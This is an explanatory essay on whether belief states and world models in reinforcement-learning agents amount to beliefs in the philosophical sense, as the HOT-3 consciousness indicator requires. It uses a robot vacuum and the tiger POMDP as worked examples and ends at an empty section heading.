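# Belief States and World Models in Reinforcement-Learning Agents: Are They Beliefs?

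## What the consciousness indicator asks of an agent, and what makes a state a belief

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring it the most reward over time. Researchers have built agents that play Go and video games, fly drones and control robots. Many agents cannot see everything that matters to their choices, and some of them keep a running estimate of the hidden part of their surroundings, which engineers call a belief state. Some agents also learn a world model, a component that predicts what will follow from an action, and use it to choose what to do.

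A woman who believes that it is raining takes an umbrella, worries about the washing on the line and loses some faith in the forecast that promised sun. Whether a belief state in the engineers' sense is also a belief in this ordinary sense is a question in the philosophy of mind, and it now bears on whether an AI system might be conscious. In 2023 a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists published a list of features that would make an AI system a better candidate for consciousness. One is having beliefs, of a particular sort, that guide what the system does. Judging whether an agent has this feature takes some knowledge of how the agent works and a view on what a belief is.

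### How a reinforcement-learning agent works

Imagine a robot vacuum cleaner that learns its job by reinforcement learning. At each moment it receives an observation: a camera frame, a signal from the bumper, the battery level. It responds with an action, such as driving forward, turning or heading for the charging dock. The training program then sends it a reward, which is just a number: one point, say, for every gram of dust, and minus fifty for running flat in the hallway. The cycle repeats many thousands of times, and the learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that its total reward over a run goes up. Researchers usually write that total as

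G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Because training raises the whole sum, the agent can learn to visit the dock, which yields no dust, for the sake of the dust that a full battery will let it collect afterwards.

The policy is the rule or network that maps the agent's current state to an action. Many agents also have a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given state. For a robot vacuum, this estimate would be high if it were charged and at the door of a dirty kitchen, and low if it were at the far end of the flat with two per cent of its battery left.

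Agents differ in what they store about the consequences of their actions. Suppose the vacuum is in the hallway and has time to clean one room. The bedroom always yields 4 grams of dust. The kitchen yields 10 grams if its door is open and nothing if it is shut, and the door is open on seven days in ten. A model-based agent stores these facts, or a learned approximation to them, and calculates that the kitchen yields 0.7 × 10 = 7 grams on average, so it goes there. A model-free agent doesn't store these facts. Over many runs it learns a value for each action, 7 for going to the kitchen and 4 for going to the bedroom, and it picks the action with the larger value. On an ordinary day both agents go to the kitchen, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them.

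Then the owner decides that kitchen dust no longer earns points. Once the model-based agent learns this, it changes the reward from 10 to 0 and goes to the bedroom on the next run. The model-free agent has to drive to the kitchen, earn nothing and lower its stored value of 7 a little each time. If every empty trip takes a tenth off the stored value, it drops below 4 after six trips.

The contrast is less clear in practice. An agent may use its learned model only during training, to generate practice runs that train the policy, and then choose its actions directly from the policy. An agent with a model may or may not also be able to try out possible actions in it before each move, which is known as search at decision time.

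The vacuum in the hallway cannot see the kitchen door around the corner. Engineers call this a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent gets only incomplete or noisy information about the true state. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), a paper on agents that act through a language model, gives the usual account, in which the agent combines each new observation with its previous belief state to get an updated one, which it uses to choose its next action. If the vacuum's microphone picks up the click of a latch, the probability that the door is shut might rise from 0.3 to 0.9. The kitchen's expected yield then falls to 1 gram, so the vacuum goes to the bedroom.

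Strictly, the belief state is the full probability distribution over the possible true states, given everything the agent has observed and done so far. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) explains that an agent's history of observations and actions gets longer with every step, but the agent can choose actions just as well using the belief state in place of that history.

### The indicator

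The list of features comes from *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023). They adopt computational functionalism as a working hypothesis. This is the thesis that performing the right kind of computation is necessary and sufficient for consciousness, and they concede that many philosophers dispute it. On that assumption, they derive fourteen "indicator properties" from what the leading neuroscientific theories of consciousness would require of a machine. Four come from higher-order theories, according to which a mental state is conscious only if the system in some way represents or monitors that state. The third of these, HOT-3, is the one that mentions belief.

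HOT-3, as Butlin and colleagues define it, has two halves. The system must be an agent that acts on the basis of a "general" system for forming beliefs and choosing actions, and it must have a "strong disposition" to revise its beliefs in line with the results of metacognitive monitoring. Metacognitive monitoring here means a process by which the system assesses its own states, above all whether its perceptions are trustworthy.

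*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) quotes the 2023 report's wording of HOT-3 and tests language models for its two halves separately. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (*Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, 2025) restates the general method, in which indicators still inform a person's degree of confidence that a system is conscious but do not settle the matter.

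How an indicator could do that is easiest to see in the notation of *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, a commentary on the method. Write C for "this system is conscious" and I for "this system has the indicator". Then

P(C | I) / P(¬C | I) = P(C) / P(¬C) × P(I | C) / P(I | ¬C)

Finding HOT-3 in a system multiplies the odds that the system is conscious by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often conscious systems have HOT-3 than non-conscious ones do. If conscious systems had it five times as often, finding it would multiply the odds by five. The commentary objects that nobody can check this ratio for machines, because a check would need artificial systems for which we already knew both whether they have HOT-3 and whether they are conscious. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the narrower question of whether an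 agent has beliefs that guide its actions. Researchers can investigate that by examining the agent's internal workings or by changing its situation and watching what it does.

HOT-3 requires much more than agency. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's well-known textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, which includes thermostats. Butlin and colleagues add that the system's outputs must affect its later inputs, that it must pursue goals, and that it must have learned to produce outputs that further them. Typical reinforcement-learning agents, including model-free ones, meet all these criteria. Bandit systems are the exception, because they learn from reward in settings where their choices don't affect what they see next. The list therefore has a separate indicator for agency, AE-1. Any system that meets the first half of HOT-3 also meets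 AE-1, but the reverse does not hold. For example, the model-free vacuum is an agent by these criteria, yet we have so far seen no reason to credit it with a general system for forming beliefs.

### Why a theory of perception ends up requiring beliefs

HOT-3 derives from perceptual reality monitoring theory, whose main advocates are the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau and the philosopher Matthias Michel. (Michel is also one of the nineteen authors.) The theory starts from a problem that any perceptual system faces. Activity in the visual parts of a brain can come from an object in front of the eyes, but it can also linger after the object has gone, or come from expectation, imagination, dreams, memory or random noise. According to the theory, the brain has an automatic mechanism that distinguishes these cases, and a perception is conscious when the mechanism marks it as a reliable sign of reality.

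In a 2006 experiment that advocates cite, Lau and Richard Passingham showed people shapes that were hard to see because a second image, the mask, followed almost at once. People named each shape, then pressed a key to report whether they had seen it or guessed. At two timings of the mask, they named the shapes equally well but differed in how often they reported seeing them. If reports of seeing are a fair guide to experience, then people can take in a stimulus equally well but differ in whether they experience it, so something besides the quality of the visual signal must make the difference. According to the theory, that something is the monitor. The experiment is consistent with this proposal but also with others, and it doesn't show what the monitor has to be connected to.

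That last point is what matters for HOT-3, because monitors are easy to build. A generative adversarial network, for example, pairs a program that makes images with a second program that learns to tell those images from real ones. Lau has suggested that such a network may have a version of the monitoring his theory describes. But in work from 2021 and 2022, he and Michel denied that any AI system of the time met the theory's conditions. They require the monitor's output to go to a system for "general belief-formation and rational decision-making", as quoted by Butlin and colleagues. The 2023 report gives two reasons for this.

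One argument concerns what Lau and Michel call the assertoric force of experience. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in arrowheads that point opposite ways, and one line looks longer. Measuring the lines changes what a person believes about them but not how they look. Conscious perceptions still incline people to accept them even after they have decided against them, and people cannot directly switch this inclination off. An account of consciousness should explain this inclination, and to do so it needs a system of beliefs that perceptions can influence. This explains why HOT-3 refers to a "strong disposition" to update beliefs. Automatic updating would be the wrong requirement, because someone who has measured the lines feels the pull and resists it. Imagined scenes are an awkward case, since they exert little or no such pull, and Butlin and colleagues suggest that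 the monitor may simply classify them differently.

The other reason is that the monitor's label gets its meaning from how the rest of the agent uses it. Suppose the vacuum has a unit that scores every camera frame between 0 and 1, and the scores go into a log file that no other part of the machine uses. Nothing makes a score of 0.9 mean "this is real" rather than "this is bright". Now suppose that a wall in a camera frame is added to the map the vacuum steers by only if the frame scores above 0.8. The score now marks a frame as real, because the rest of the machine treats high-scoring frames as showing how things are. On this argument, a reality monitor requires an agent that relies on the monitor's labels when it acts.

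The reasoning so far is persuasive if one grants the theory, but the next step is more open to doubt. Lau and Michel hold that relying on a perception means believing what it represents, and that beliefs form a holistic system in which the agent can in principle draw on any belief when it examines any other or reasons about what to do. The rewired vacuum relies on its tagged frames, but it needs only a map and a steering routine, not such a system. So the argument about labels shows that the monitor needs a consumer, while the holism comes from a view of belief that one could reject while keeping the rest of the theory. A critic might also reject the need for agency altogether. Some philosophers, including Galen Strawson, hold that a being wholly incapable of action could still have experiences.

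Butlin and colleagues use a milder test when they discuss how to build a system with HOT-3. They write that a plausible necessary condition for forming beliefs, which may also be sufficient for this purpose, is that the system selects actions by instrumental reasoning, meaning reasoning about which action will bring about which result. Researchers on animal behaviour distinguish habit from goal-directed action, in which the animal combines what it knows about an action's results with how much it wants them. Computational neuroscientists interpret goal-directed action in animals as a form of model-based reinforcement learning, and the 2023 report adopts their interpretation, which brings the indicator close to ordinary engineering.

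The milder test and the holistic picture can give different verdicts on the same machine. A chess program that searches through possible moves reasons instrumentally about each one, but it can use what it represents about the board only to play chess. It is a fair candidate for the first half of HOT-3 on the milder test but a poor one on the holistic test, because it does not meet the requirement that the system be "general". Much of the disagreement over agents of this kind arises because people apply different tests.

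### Three standards for belief

Philosophers have argued for a century, without machines in mind, about what makes a state a belief. We will call their answers, from most lenient to most demanding, the guidance standard, the belief-and-desire standard and the inferential standard.

On the guidance standard, a belief is a state that carries information about the world and guides behaviour because it carries that information. In 1929 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey compared belief to a map by which the believer steers, and in a 1988 book Fred Dretske gave the idea a causal form that suits learning machines. The metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature and so switches the boiler on, but an engineer arranged that connection. In an animal that learns, an inner state comes to control a movement because the state indicated conditions in which the movement succeeded. For Dretske,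 this is why the animal's own representations explain its behaviour, whereas the thermostat's behaviour is explained by its designer. The standard is appealing because it allows for beliefs in animals and infants, which have no language in which to state them. Reinforcement-learning agents meet it fairly well, since training does to their internal states roughly what Dretske describes.

The standard is weak because it can be interpreted to require very little. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues adopt a functionalist view of belief, on which beliefs are internal maps that guide behaviour, rather than an epistemic view, on which believing something means holding it true. They define a language model's beliefs as representations of concepts that emerge inside it in response to an input. When a model is asked for the capital of France after a line that credits the BBC with the answer "New York",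 it forms representations of both Paris and New York, and the definition counts both as competing beliefs. A person in that position would think of New York but believe that the capital is Paris.

The paper partly answers this worry. It measures "belief dominance", which is how often each candidate answer appears when the researchers decode the model's internal activity into text, averaged over all layers and reasoning steps. The dominant candidate predicts the model's final answer, and the researchers steered that answer in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of cases by amplifying a chosen candidate inside the model. This is good evidence of an inner state that guides action, but weaker evidence that the model accepts one answer and rejects the other, which is a large part of what people mean by believing.

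The belief-and-desire standard also requires beliefs to be distinct from desires, because a belief alone does not explain an action. The belief that the kitchen door is open explains why the vacuum goes to the kitchen only if the vacuum wants something there. The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson applied this idea to animals in 1990. On their account, an animal acts in a goal-directed way when it can learn separately what an action leads to and what the result is worth, and combine the two to choose. The standard test in their field is to change the value of a result and see whether the action changes at once. The number 7 in the model-free vacuum fails the belief-and-desire standard because it mixes information about outcomes with information about their value. It reflects how often the door is open, how much dust lies behind it and how many points a gram earns, and no part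 of the agent stores any of these separately. One can say that the agent is disposed to go to the kitchen, but it is hard to point to anything in it that represents how things are, as distinct from what to do.

The philosopher Dung draws the same line in *Understanding Artificial Agency*. In what he calls goal-directed control, a system separately represents how valuable outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and uses both to calculate the best action. In habitual control, it learns the values of actions directly. He matches the two with particular forms of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning. He also cautions that nobody knows how widespread goal-directed control is among animals. Its absence in a machine may therefore be less damning than it looks. People do much of what they do from habit, and they still have beliefs. The standard is whether a system can combine information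 with a separate goal, even if it doesn't always do so.

Some states carry information, guide action and work alongside separate desires, but the rest of the mind cannot use them. Stephen Stich (1978) called such states subdoxastic, meaning roughly "below belief". His examples include the states from which the visual system computes distance and the rules of grammar that linguists suppose speakers have stored. A stored rule shapes every sentence a speaker utters, but if a linguist proposes a theory that contradicts it, the speaker does not infer from the rule that the theory is wrong. Stich thought beliefs differ from subdoxastic states in two ways. People have conscious access to their beliefs, and beliefs are inferentially integrated, so each can combine with a great many others to yield new ones. An indicator of consciousness can use only the second difference, the inferential standard,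 because relying on conscious access would assume what the indicator is supposed to help find out.

In a 1982 book, Gareth Evans proposed a related condition, the generality constraint. A thinker who can think that one thing has a certain property, and that a second thing has another, must also be able to think the same with the properties swapped. If the vacuum can represent that the kitchen is dusty and the bedroom is dark, it should also be able to represent that the bedroom is dusty and the kitchen is dark, whether or not either has ever mattered to its reward. A network that has learned a single undivided signal for "dusty kitchen, go there" fails the condition.

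Lau and Michel's holistic picture is a version of the inferential standard, so the strict reading of HOT-3 has the same problems. Nobody's beliefs are fully integrated. People hold opinions in one part of their lives that contradict what they assume in another, and may never notice. Much also depends on the phrase "in principle", and it is unclear how to apply it to a machine, since one might always add a module to connect whatever is currently unconnected.

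Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak's account of belief, designed for comparing species, handles the difficulty by allowing degrees, and Dung adopts it for AI. On this account, a system has beliefs if it meets three conditions. Its informational states must be sufficiently separate from its motivational ones and able to combine, to varying degrees, with one another and with different motivations. They must also have some internal structure, typically elements that stand for objects or properties. Finally, the system must be sensitive to new information, able to group it by the thing or situation it concerns, and adjust its informational states in light of new evidence. Dung calls this account demanding but thinks some present or near-future model-based agents could conceivably satisfy it. Patrick Butlin has claimed that model-based agents act on reasons, but Dung doubts that satisfying the account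 would be enough for that, because the reasons might not be the system's own. He suggests that a system might need to represent its reasons as reasons, reflect on them, and endorse or reject them.

There is also a dispute, relevant to all three standards, about whether to look for beliefs in a system's dispositions or in its inner workings. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) uses the term narrow dispositionalism for the view that having beliefs and desires depends only on a system's behavioural and cognitive dispositions. The paper argues that on this theory, and on many others, agents that use a language model to plan and act can have beliefs and desires. It allows that psychofunctionalists, who look to psychology for the roles that define belief, may disagree because they may think the inner workings of such agents differ too much from those of humans. HOT-3 also depends on a system's inner workings.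 Butlin and colleagues distrust behavioural tests because developers can train a system to imitate human behaviour while it works in a quite different way. They add that knowing a system's architecture and training may not be enough either, since training can produce a model of the environment that nobody designed, or fail to produce an expected one. Researchers then have to examine what the network's internal activity encodes.

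### State belief and model belief

The vacuum has two kinds of information that the word "belief" might cover. A state belief is an estimate of the present situation, such as that the kitchen door is shut, and the next observation may overturn it. Model beliefs are what the agent has stored about how its world works and what is rewarded in it, such as that the door is open seven days in ten, that the kitchen gathers more dust than the bedroom, and that a gram of dust earns a point. In a neural network, a state belief is usually held in the network's activity, a vector of numbers that changes from moment to moment and that engineers call a latent state. Model beliefs are usually held in the weights, the connection strengths that training sets and that stay fixed afterwards.

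An agent can have one kind without the other. A program that plays Go sees the whole board, so it has nothing to estimate about the present position, but it can have an elaborate model of what follows from a move. Conversely, an agent can track what it cannot see without having a separate model. It cannot compute the engineers' belief state this way, because working out how likely the door is to be shut after a click requires some figure for how often shut doors click. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* concludes that model-free learning cannot use the exact belief state, and proposes instead an "agent state", a looser summary of the history that need not depend on a model. A network with a memory can learn such a summary from reward alone. If the summary happens to track the door, the information about clicks must be somewhere in the network's weights, mixed into the rule that updates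 its memory, and the agent cannot consult it for any other purpose.

This distinction affects how HOT-3 applies to agents. A disposition to update beliefs when a monitor judges a perception reliable is mainly a disposition to update state beliefs, such as that there is a wall here or that the door is shut. An agent with fixed weights can update only these. The woman with the umbrella can also revise her view of how the world works after a single experience, as when rain contradicts the forecast and she lowers her opinion of the forecaster. Most trained agents cannot do this. If the door is open every day for a month, the vacuum detects this each time, but its model still gives a 30% chance that the door will be shut. On a holistic picture of belief this is a serious gap, since evidence that reaches one set of beliefs should be able to reach the others.

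Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who study language models, acknowledge that training could be seen as the process in which a model forms its beliefs, but they count only what changes while the model is producing a single answer. Their results therefore concern state beliefs in the sense used here, though people would hold the facts involved, such as which city is the capital of France, as standing knowledge. The boundary between the two can also depend on the agent. An agent trained on many different tasks may keep, in its fast-changing activity, an estimate of which task it now faces and what that task rewards. It can then revise within minutes information that another agent stores in its weights.

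### Four questions to put to an agent

The standards and the distinction between state and model beliefs suggest four questions, whose answers can differ for the same agent.

1. Does the agent have a state that stands for the world, and does evidence revise it? In some agents the programmer wrote the belief state down explicitly, and anyone can read it. In a trained network researchers usually look for it with a probe, a small classifier that learns to read a given fact, such as whether the door is shut, out of the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present. It does not show that the agent uses it, and for that one has to alter the state and see whether the behaviour follows, as in the experiments that steered language models' answers.

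2. Does that state select the action together with a separate goal? This is the belief-and-desire standard as a test. Keep the agent's information as it is, change what is worth pursuing, and see whether the choice changes without a fresh round of trial and error. An agent can pass the first question and fail this one: a model-free vacuum with a good memory may track the door perfectly and still have its preference for kitchens fused into its policy.

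3. Can the state serve goals other than the one for which the agent trained? Suppose the owner wants to know whether the cat is locked in the kitchen. The vacuum's estimate that the door is shut bears directly on this, and a person who had the same information would use it without being taught to. If the vacuum can use the estimate only to decide where to clean, it has a task-bound state estimate, one that serves a single trained task and is of no use for other goals or in other reasoning. The word "general" in HOT-3 turns on this question, and so does the inferential standard.

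4. Does an estimate of the state's reliability change it? Here it is easy to mistake one thing for another. A vacuum that puts the probability of a shut door at 0.9 has a measure of uncertainty about the door. The second half of HOT-3 concerns an assessment of the vacuum's own perceptions, for example that its microphone has been picking up noise from the motor, and that the click on which the 0.9 rests may never have happened. The agent passes if such an assessment brings the 0.9 back down.

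## The tiger problem: an agent with an exact belief state

These questions are easiest to ask about an agent whose belief state a programmer wrote down explicitly. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) works through a small example in which an agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. The agent loses 100 points if it opens the tiger's door and gains 10 if it opens the other. It can also listen, which loses it 1 point, but it hears the growl from the correct side only 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger behind a randomly chosen door.

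### The six parts and the update formula

To state this as a POMDP, a designer specifies six things:

- S is the set of states the world can be in. Here there are two, tiger on the left and tiger on the right.
- A is the set of actions: open the left door, open the right door, or listen.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′. Listening leaves the tiger where it is. Opening a door puts it behind either door with probability 0.5.
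- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, so here 10, −100 or −1.
- Ω is the set of possible observations: a growl from the left or a growl from the right.
- O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. For listening it is 0.85 for the correct side and 0.15 for the wrong one. For opening a door it is 0.5 for each side, so that sound carries no information.

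The agent never observes the state itself. It keeps a belief state b, which gives each state s a probability b(s). When it has taken action a and observed o, it replaces b with a new belief state b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum runs over every state the world might have been in before the action. It gives the probability that the world is now in s′, before the agent takes the new observation into account. Multiplying by O(s′, a, o) gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely. Dividing by Pr(o | a, b), the overall probability of observing o, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule applied once per step. The Kalman filter, which engineers use to track quantities such as position, performs the same kind of update when the uncertainty follows a bell curve.

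T matters little in the tiger problem, because listening doesn't move the tiger. It matters more in another of the paper's examples, a robot in a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look alike. When the robot tries to go east, it succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise moves west. It starts with a probability of one third on each ordinary square. If it tries to go east and does not see the goal, the probabilities for the first, second and fourth squares become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If it tries again and still does not see the goal, they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot is now fairly confident that it is in the fourth square, based on its attempted moves and on not having seen the goal.

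### Listening until it is safe to open

The tiger agent begins with a probability of 0.5 for each side. Suppose it listens and hears a growl from the left. The formula gives

b′(left) = (0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

If the next growl also comes from the left, the agent replaces 0.5 with 0.85 and gets 0.7225 / 0.745, or about 0.97. The right-hand door is safer. If p is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door is worth 10p − 100(1 − p) on average.

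| Growls heard, all from the left | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Expected value of opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 9.4 |

Listening always yields −1, so an agent with one move left should open a door only if 10p − 100(1 − p) is greater than −1, where p is the probability that the door is safe. That requires p above 0.9. After one growl, the agent thinks the right-hand door is probably safe, but it should listen again because a 15% chance of losing 100 points outweighs an 85% chance of gaining 10.

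An agent with more moves left must also consider what it will know later. Suppose it has two moves left and a probability of 0.97 that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right door now would earn 6.7 points on average, but the tiger would then move and the best remaining action would be to listen, for a total of 5.7. If the agent listens first, it will probably hear a third growl from the left and open the door with more confidence, for an average total of 6.6. Kaelbling and colleagues found that with two or three moves left the best plan never starts by opening a door.

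For a game that goes on indefinitely, their algorithm finds a simple rule in which the agent keeps listening until it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other. With a lead of two, the agent listens about 2.7 times per round, opens the tiger's door in about 3% of rounds and earns an average of 1.08 points per move. Waiting for a lead of three is safer but slower, and the average falls to 0.98. Opening after a single growl would lose an average of 3.75 points per move.

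### Planning over beliefs

The agent does not need to remember the growls. Two growls from the left give a probability of 0.97, and so does the sequence left, right, left, left, because a growl on one side exactly cancels a growl on the other. An agent that kept the whole sequence would know nothing more about where the tiger is now. Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* gives two conditions that any summary must meet for an agent to lose nothing by relying on it. The summary must be enough to predict the next reward and its own next value, and the belief state meets both conditions.

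As a result, the agent can treat its belief as its situation and plan as if it could see everything. If it listens when its belief is 0.5, the belief moves to 0.85 or 0.15 with equal probability. If it listens at 0.85, the belief moves to 0.97 with probability 0.745 and back to 0.5 with probability 0.255. The reward for an action is the average of its rewards in the possible states, weighted by the belief. Mathematically, this is an ordinary decision problem with no hidden state, but it has infinitely many situations because the belief can be any probability between 0 and 1.

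In this version of the problem, as Kaelbling and colleagues remark, the agent seems to be "rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". They reply that its beliefs match the true probabilities because its model is correct. The reply is sound, but it depends entirely on the model. If the agent heard correctly only 65% of the time, the probability that the tiger was on the left after two growls from the left would be 0.78. The agent would still calculate 0.97 and open the right-hand door, expecting to gain 6.7 points when it would actually lose 14.7 on average.

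Planning over beliefs also explains why the agent listens. Listening never earns a reward or moves the tiger, so it is worth its penalty only because it tends to move the belief towards 0 or 1, where the agent can choose a door with confidence. The planner needs no special rule about gathering information, since it values information through the same calculation as the prize. The agent's uncertainty therefore affects what it does, and the agent acts to reduce that uncertainty, which is more than a thermostat does with its temperature reading.

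### What happens when the tiger becomes less dangerous

Suppose the tiger is toothless, so the agent loses 10 points for meeting it instead of 100. After one growl from the left, the agent's probability that the tiger is on the left is still 0.85, because the update formula does not contain the reward function R. The expected reward for opening the right-hand door is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 10 = 7, compared with −1 for listening. Over many rounds, the best policy is to listen once and then open a door, which earns 3 points per move, compared with 1.8 for waiting until one side is two growls ahead.

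The same belief leads to different actions because the designer has changed the agent's rewards, which play the role of its desires. Unlike the model-free vacuum cleaner, the tiger agent keeps its information separate from its goal, with the position of the tiger in b and the penalty for meeting it in R. The belief-and-desire standard requires this separation for a state to count as a belief.

Engineers usually compute such an agent's policy in advance, as Kaelbling and colleagues do, and give the agent a table listing which action to take at each belief. Changing R afterwards does not change this table, so at a belief of 0.85 the agent will keep listening for a tiger that can barely hurt it until somebody runs the planning algorithm again. Rerunning it is easy for two doors but takes a lot of computation in general. Kaelbling and colleagues report in their 1998 paper that even their improved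 algorithm became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations.

The paper also shows how to remove the belief state from the running agent. Its "plan graph" for the tiger problem has five nodes. In three of them the agent listens, because the growls heard from each side are equal in number, the left leads by one, or the right leads by one. In the other two it opens the right door or the left door. Each growl moves a pointer from one node to another. An agent that runs the graph makes the same choices as one that calculates probabilities, but stores no probabilities.

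The two agents behave differently when the world changes. If the agent's hearing falls to 65% reliability, the best plan is to wait for a lead of five. An agent that has the model and the planner can work this out once it has the new figure. An agent that only follows the old plan graph still opens a door at a lead of two and meets the tiger in 22% of rounds. So whether the tiger agent keeps its beliefs separate from its goals depends on what we count as the agent. It does if the agent includes the planner, but if the agent is only the policy that the planner produced, the goal is already built into its choices.

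### The case against calling it belief

The method starts from what the 1998 paper describes as "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics". In the tiger problem the designer supplies this model, so the agent does not learn that there are two doors, that tigers growl or that its hearing is right 85% of the time. The designer also chose what the numbers in b mean. The first number means "tiger on the left" because a programmer gave it that label and wrote the formula to match.

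This makes the tiger agent awkward for Dretske's version of the guidance standard, because an engineer, rather than learning, connected its probability to the choice of door. Denying that the agent has a belief for that reason seems harsh. If a chick hatched with an expectation about what hawks look like, we would still call it a belief even though the chick had not learned it. Ramsey's comparison of belief to a map also allows for maps that someone else drew. But the objection does show that whatever the agent knows about tigers came from its designer, and that the agent itself only keeps track of one fact.

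A further complaint is that the agent cannot consider possibilities outside its list of states. A person in front of the doors might wonder whether there are two tigers, whether the tiger is asleep, or whether somebody is playing a recording. The agent's belief state doesn't include these possibilities. If it gave them even a low probability, evidence could raise it, but the update formula can only divide probability among the states on the list, however strange the growls become.

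How much this counts against the agent having beliefs depends on the standard. No creature can think every thought, and people don't treat a dog's inability to wonder about recordings as a reason to deny that it has beliefs. On the guidance standard and the belief-and-desire standard, the short list makes the agent's beliefs few and simple. It is a more serious problem on the inferential standard, because the agent has nothing else to combine "the tiger is on the left" with.

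### When may one read beliefs into a machine?

The plan graph raises a harder question, because it behaves like the agent with the belief state and yet stores nothing that looks like a belief. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose a formal test for such cases. They take a machine with internal states, inputs and outputs, and ask whether someone could consistently read it as an agent that is solving some POMDP. The person doing the reading supplies the POMDP, with its hidden states, its model and its rewards, and also a map that assigns to each internal state of the machine a probability distribution over the hidden states. The reading is consistent if it meets two conditions:

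1. Whenever an input takes the machine from one internal state to another, the distribution assigned to the new state is the one that Bayes' rule gives, starting from the old distribution and using the supplied model. Inputs that the model treats as impossible are exempt.
2. In each internal state, the machine's output is the best action for the assigned distribution, given the supplied rewards.

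The plan graph passes because its nodes can be assigned probabilities for "tiger on the left" that fit both its updates and its actions. The node for no lead gets 0.5, the nodes for a lead of one growl on the left and on the right get 0.85 and 0.15, and the nodes that open the right and left doors get 0.97 and 0.03. Every growl then moves the pointer as Bayes' rule requires, and each node holds the best action for its probability. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) describes a similar machine that stores only the difference between the numbers of two kinds of input, and shows that it can be read as working out which of two biased coins is producing them.

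Biehl and Virgo's test requires exact Bayesian updating, so it excludes any agent whose estimates are only approximate, including humans and most trained networks. The beliefs must be consistent, but they need not be correct. If someone put the plan graph in front of two empty cupboards, interpreting its states as beliefs about tigers would be just as valid under the test.

The rewards are also part of our interpretation, since the machine never observes them. The five-node graph is the best policy for a penalty of 100, but if we average over many rounds, it is also the best for any penalty between about 30 and 110. So nothing in the machine determines the size of the penalty within that range. A machine passes the test if it acts as an agent with separate beliefs and goals would, and it can do this without storing the two separately.

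Interpretations of this kind may be too easy to find. Virgo and colleagues note that every machine has one if the model is trivial, so that the machine has the same "belief" whatever state it is in. A non-trivial interpretation requires, at least in a machine with finitely many states, that some changes of state be impossible, because if any state could follow any other after any input, the state would carry no information about the past. Many simple machines also meet this requirement.

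McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, sharpen the problem by looking only at outward behaviour. They treat a system as trying to bring about some event, and ask for which combinations of environment and goal its behaviour would be optimal. Every system is optimal for at least one. Any deterministic system is the uniquely optimal solution to some problem, which their proof constructs by choosing an environment where any departure from the system's actual behaviour makes success impossible. By this construction, one could say that a thermostat switches the boiler on at 19 degrees because it believes that doing anything else would make success impossible.

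An observer who infers an agent's beliefs from its behaviour can also confuse them with its goals. In one example, an agent wants an event to happen at least once. On its first move it either succeeds and enters environment X or fails and enters environment Y, and it cannot tell which. X is nine times as likely as Y, but in X there is nothing left to achieve, so the agent should always act as though it were in Y. An observer who saw only its actions could conclude, consistently with those actions, that it is sure it is in Y, though a well-informed agent would think this only 10% likely. We can avoid this mistake with the exact planner by looking inside it, because it stores the belief state b separately from the reward function R.

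Some philosophers would say there is nothing further to look for. In his 1981 essay *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett argued that anything whose behaviour we can reliably and amply predict by taking "the intentional stance" is a believer in the full sense. We take this stance when we predict a thing's behaviour by asking what a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires would do. On this view, the tiger agent's probability can be a belief even if it is "just a number", since the neurons of a person who fears a tiger are also just neurons.

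Dennett's view is less permissive than it sounds, because attributing beliefs to a system is justified only if it helps us predict what the system does. Attributing a dread of disaster to the thermostat predicts nothing that we did not already know from watching it. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework identifies which attributions are consistent but not which are better or more natural, and they regard a way to judge this as a crucial piece of Dennett's idea that is still missing. They add that attributing a belief in their sense does not imply that the system reasons with it. Someone can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number is 49, and their formalism cannot distinguish the two beliefs.

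The plan graph does poorly on Dennett's test. "Listen until one side has a lead of two" is shorter than any description in terms of beliefs, and it predicts every move. Attributing beliefs to the graph even misleads us if its hearing gets worse, because we would expect a sensible agent to wait for a larger lead, and the graph does not. The agent that replans does much better on the test. If we know that it thinks the tiger is probably on the left, and how large its penalty is for opening the tiger's door, we can predict what it will do for any penalty and any hearing accuracy. Without attributing beliefs, we would need a new rule for each case. So even an interpretationist, the philosophical term for someone who shares Dennett's general view, has reason to distinguish two machines that behave identically in the original game.

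### The four questions put to the tiger agent

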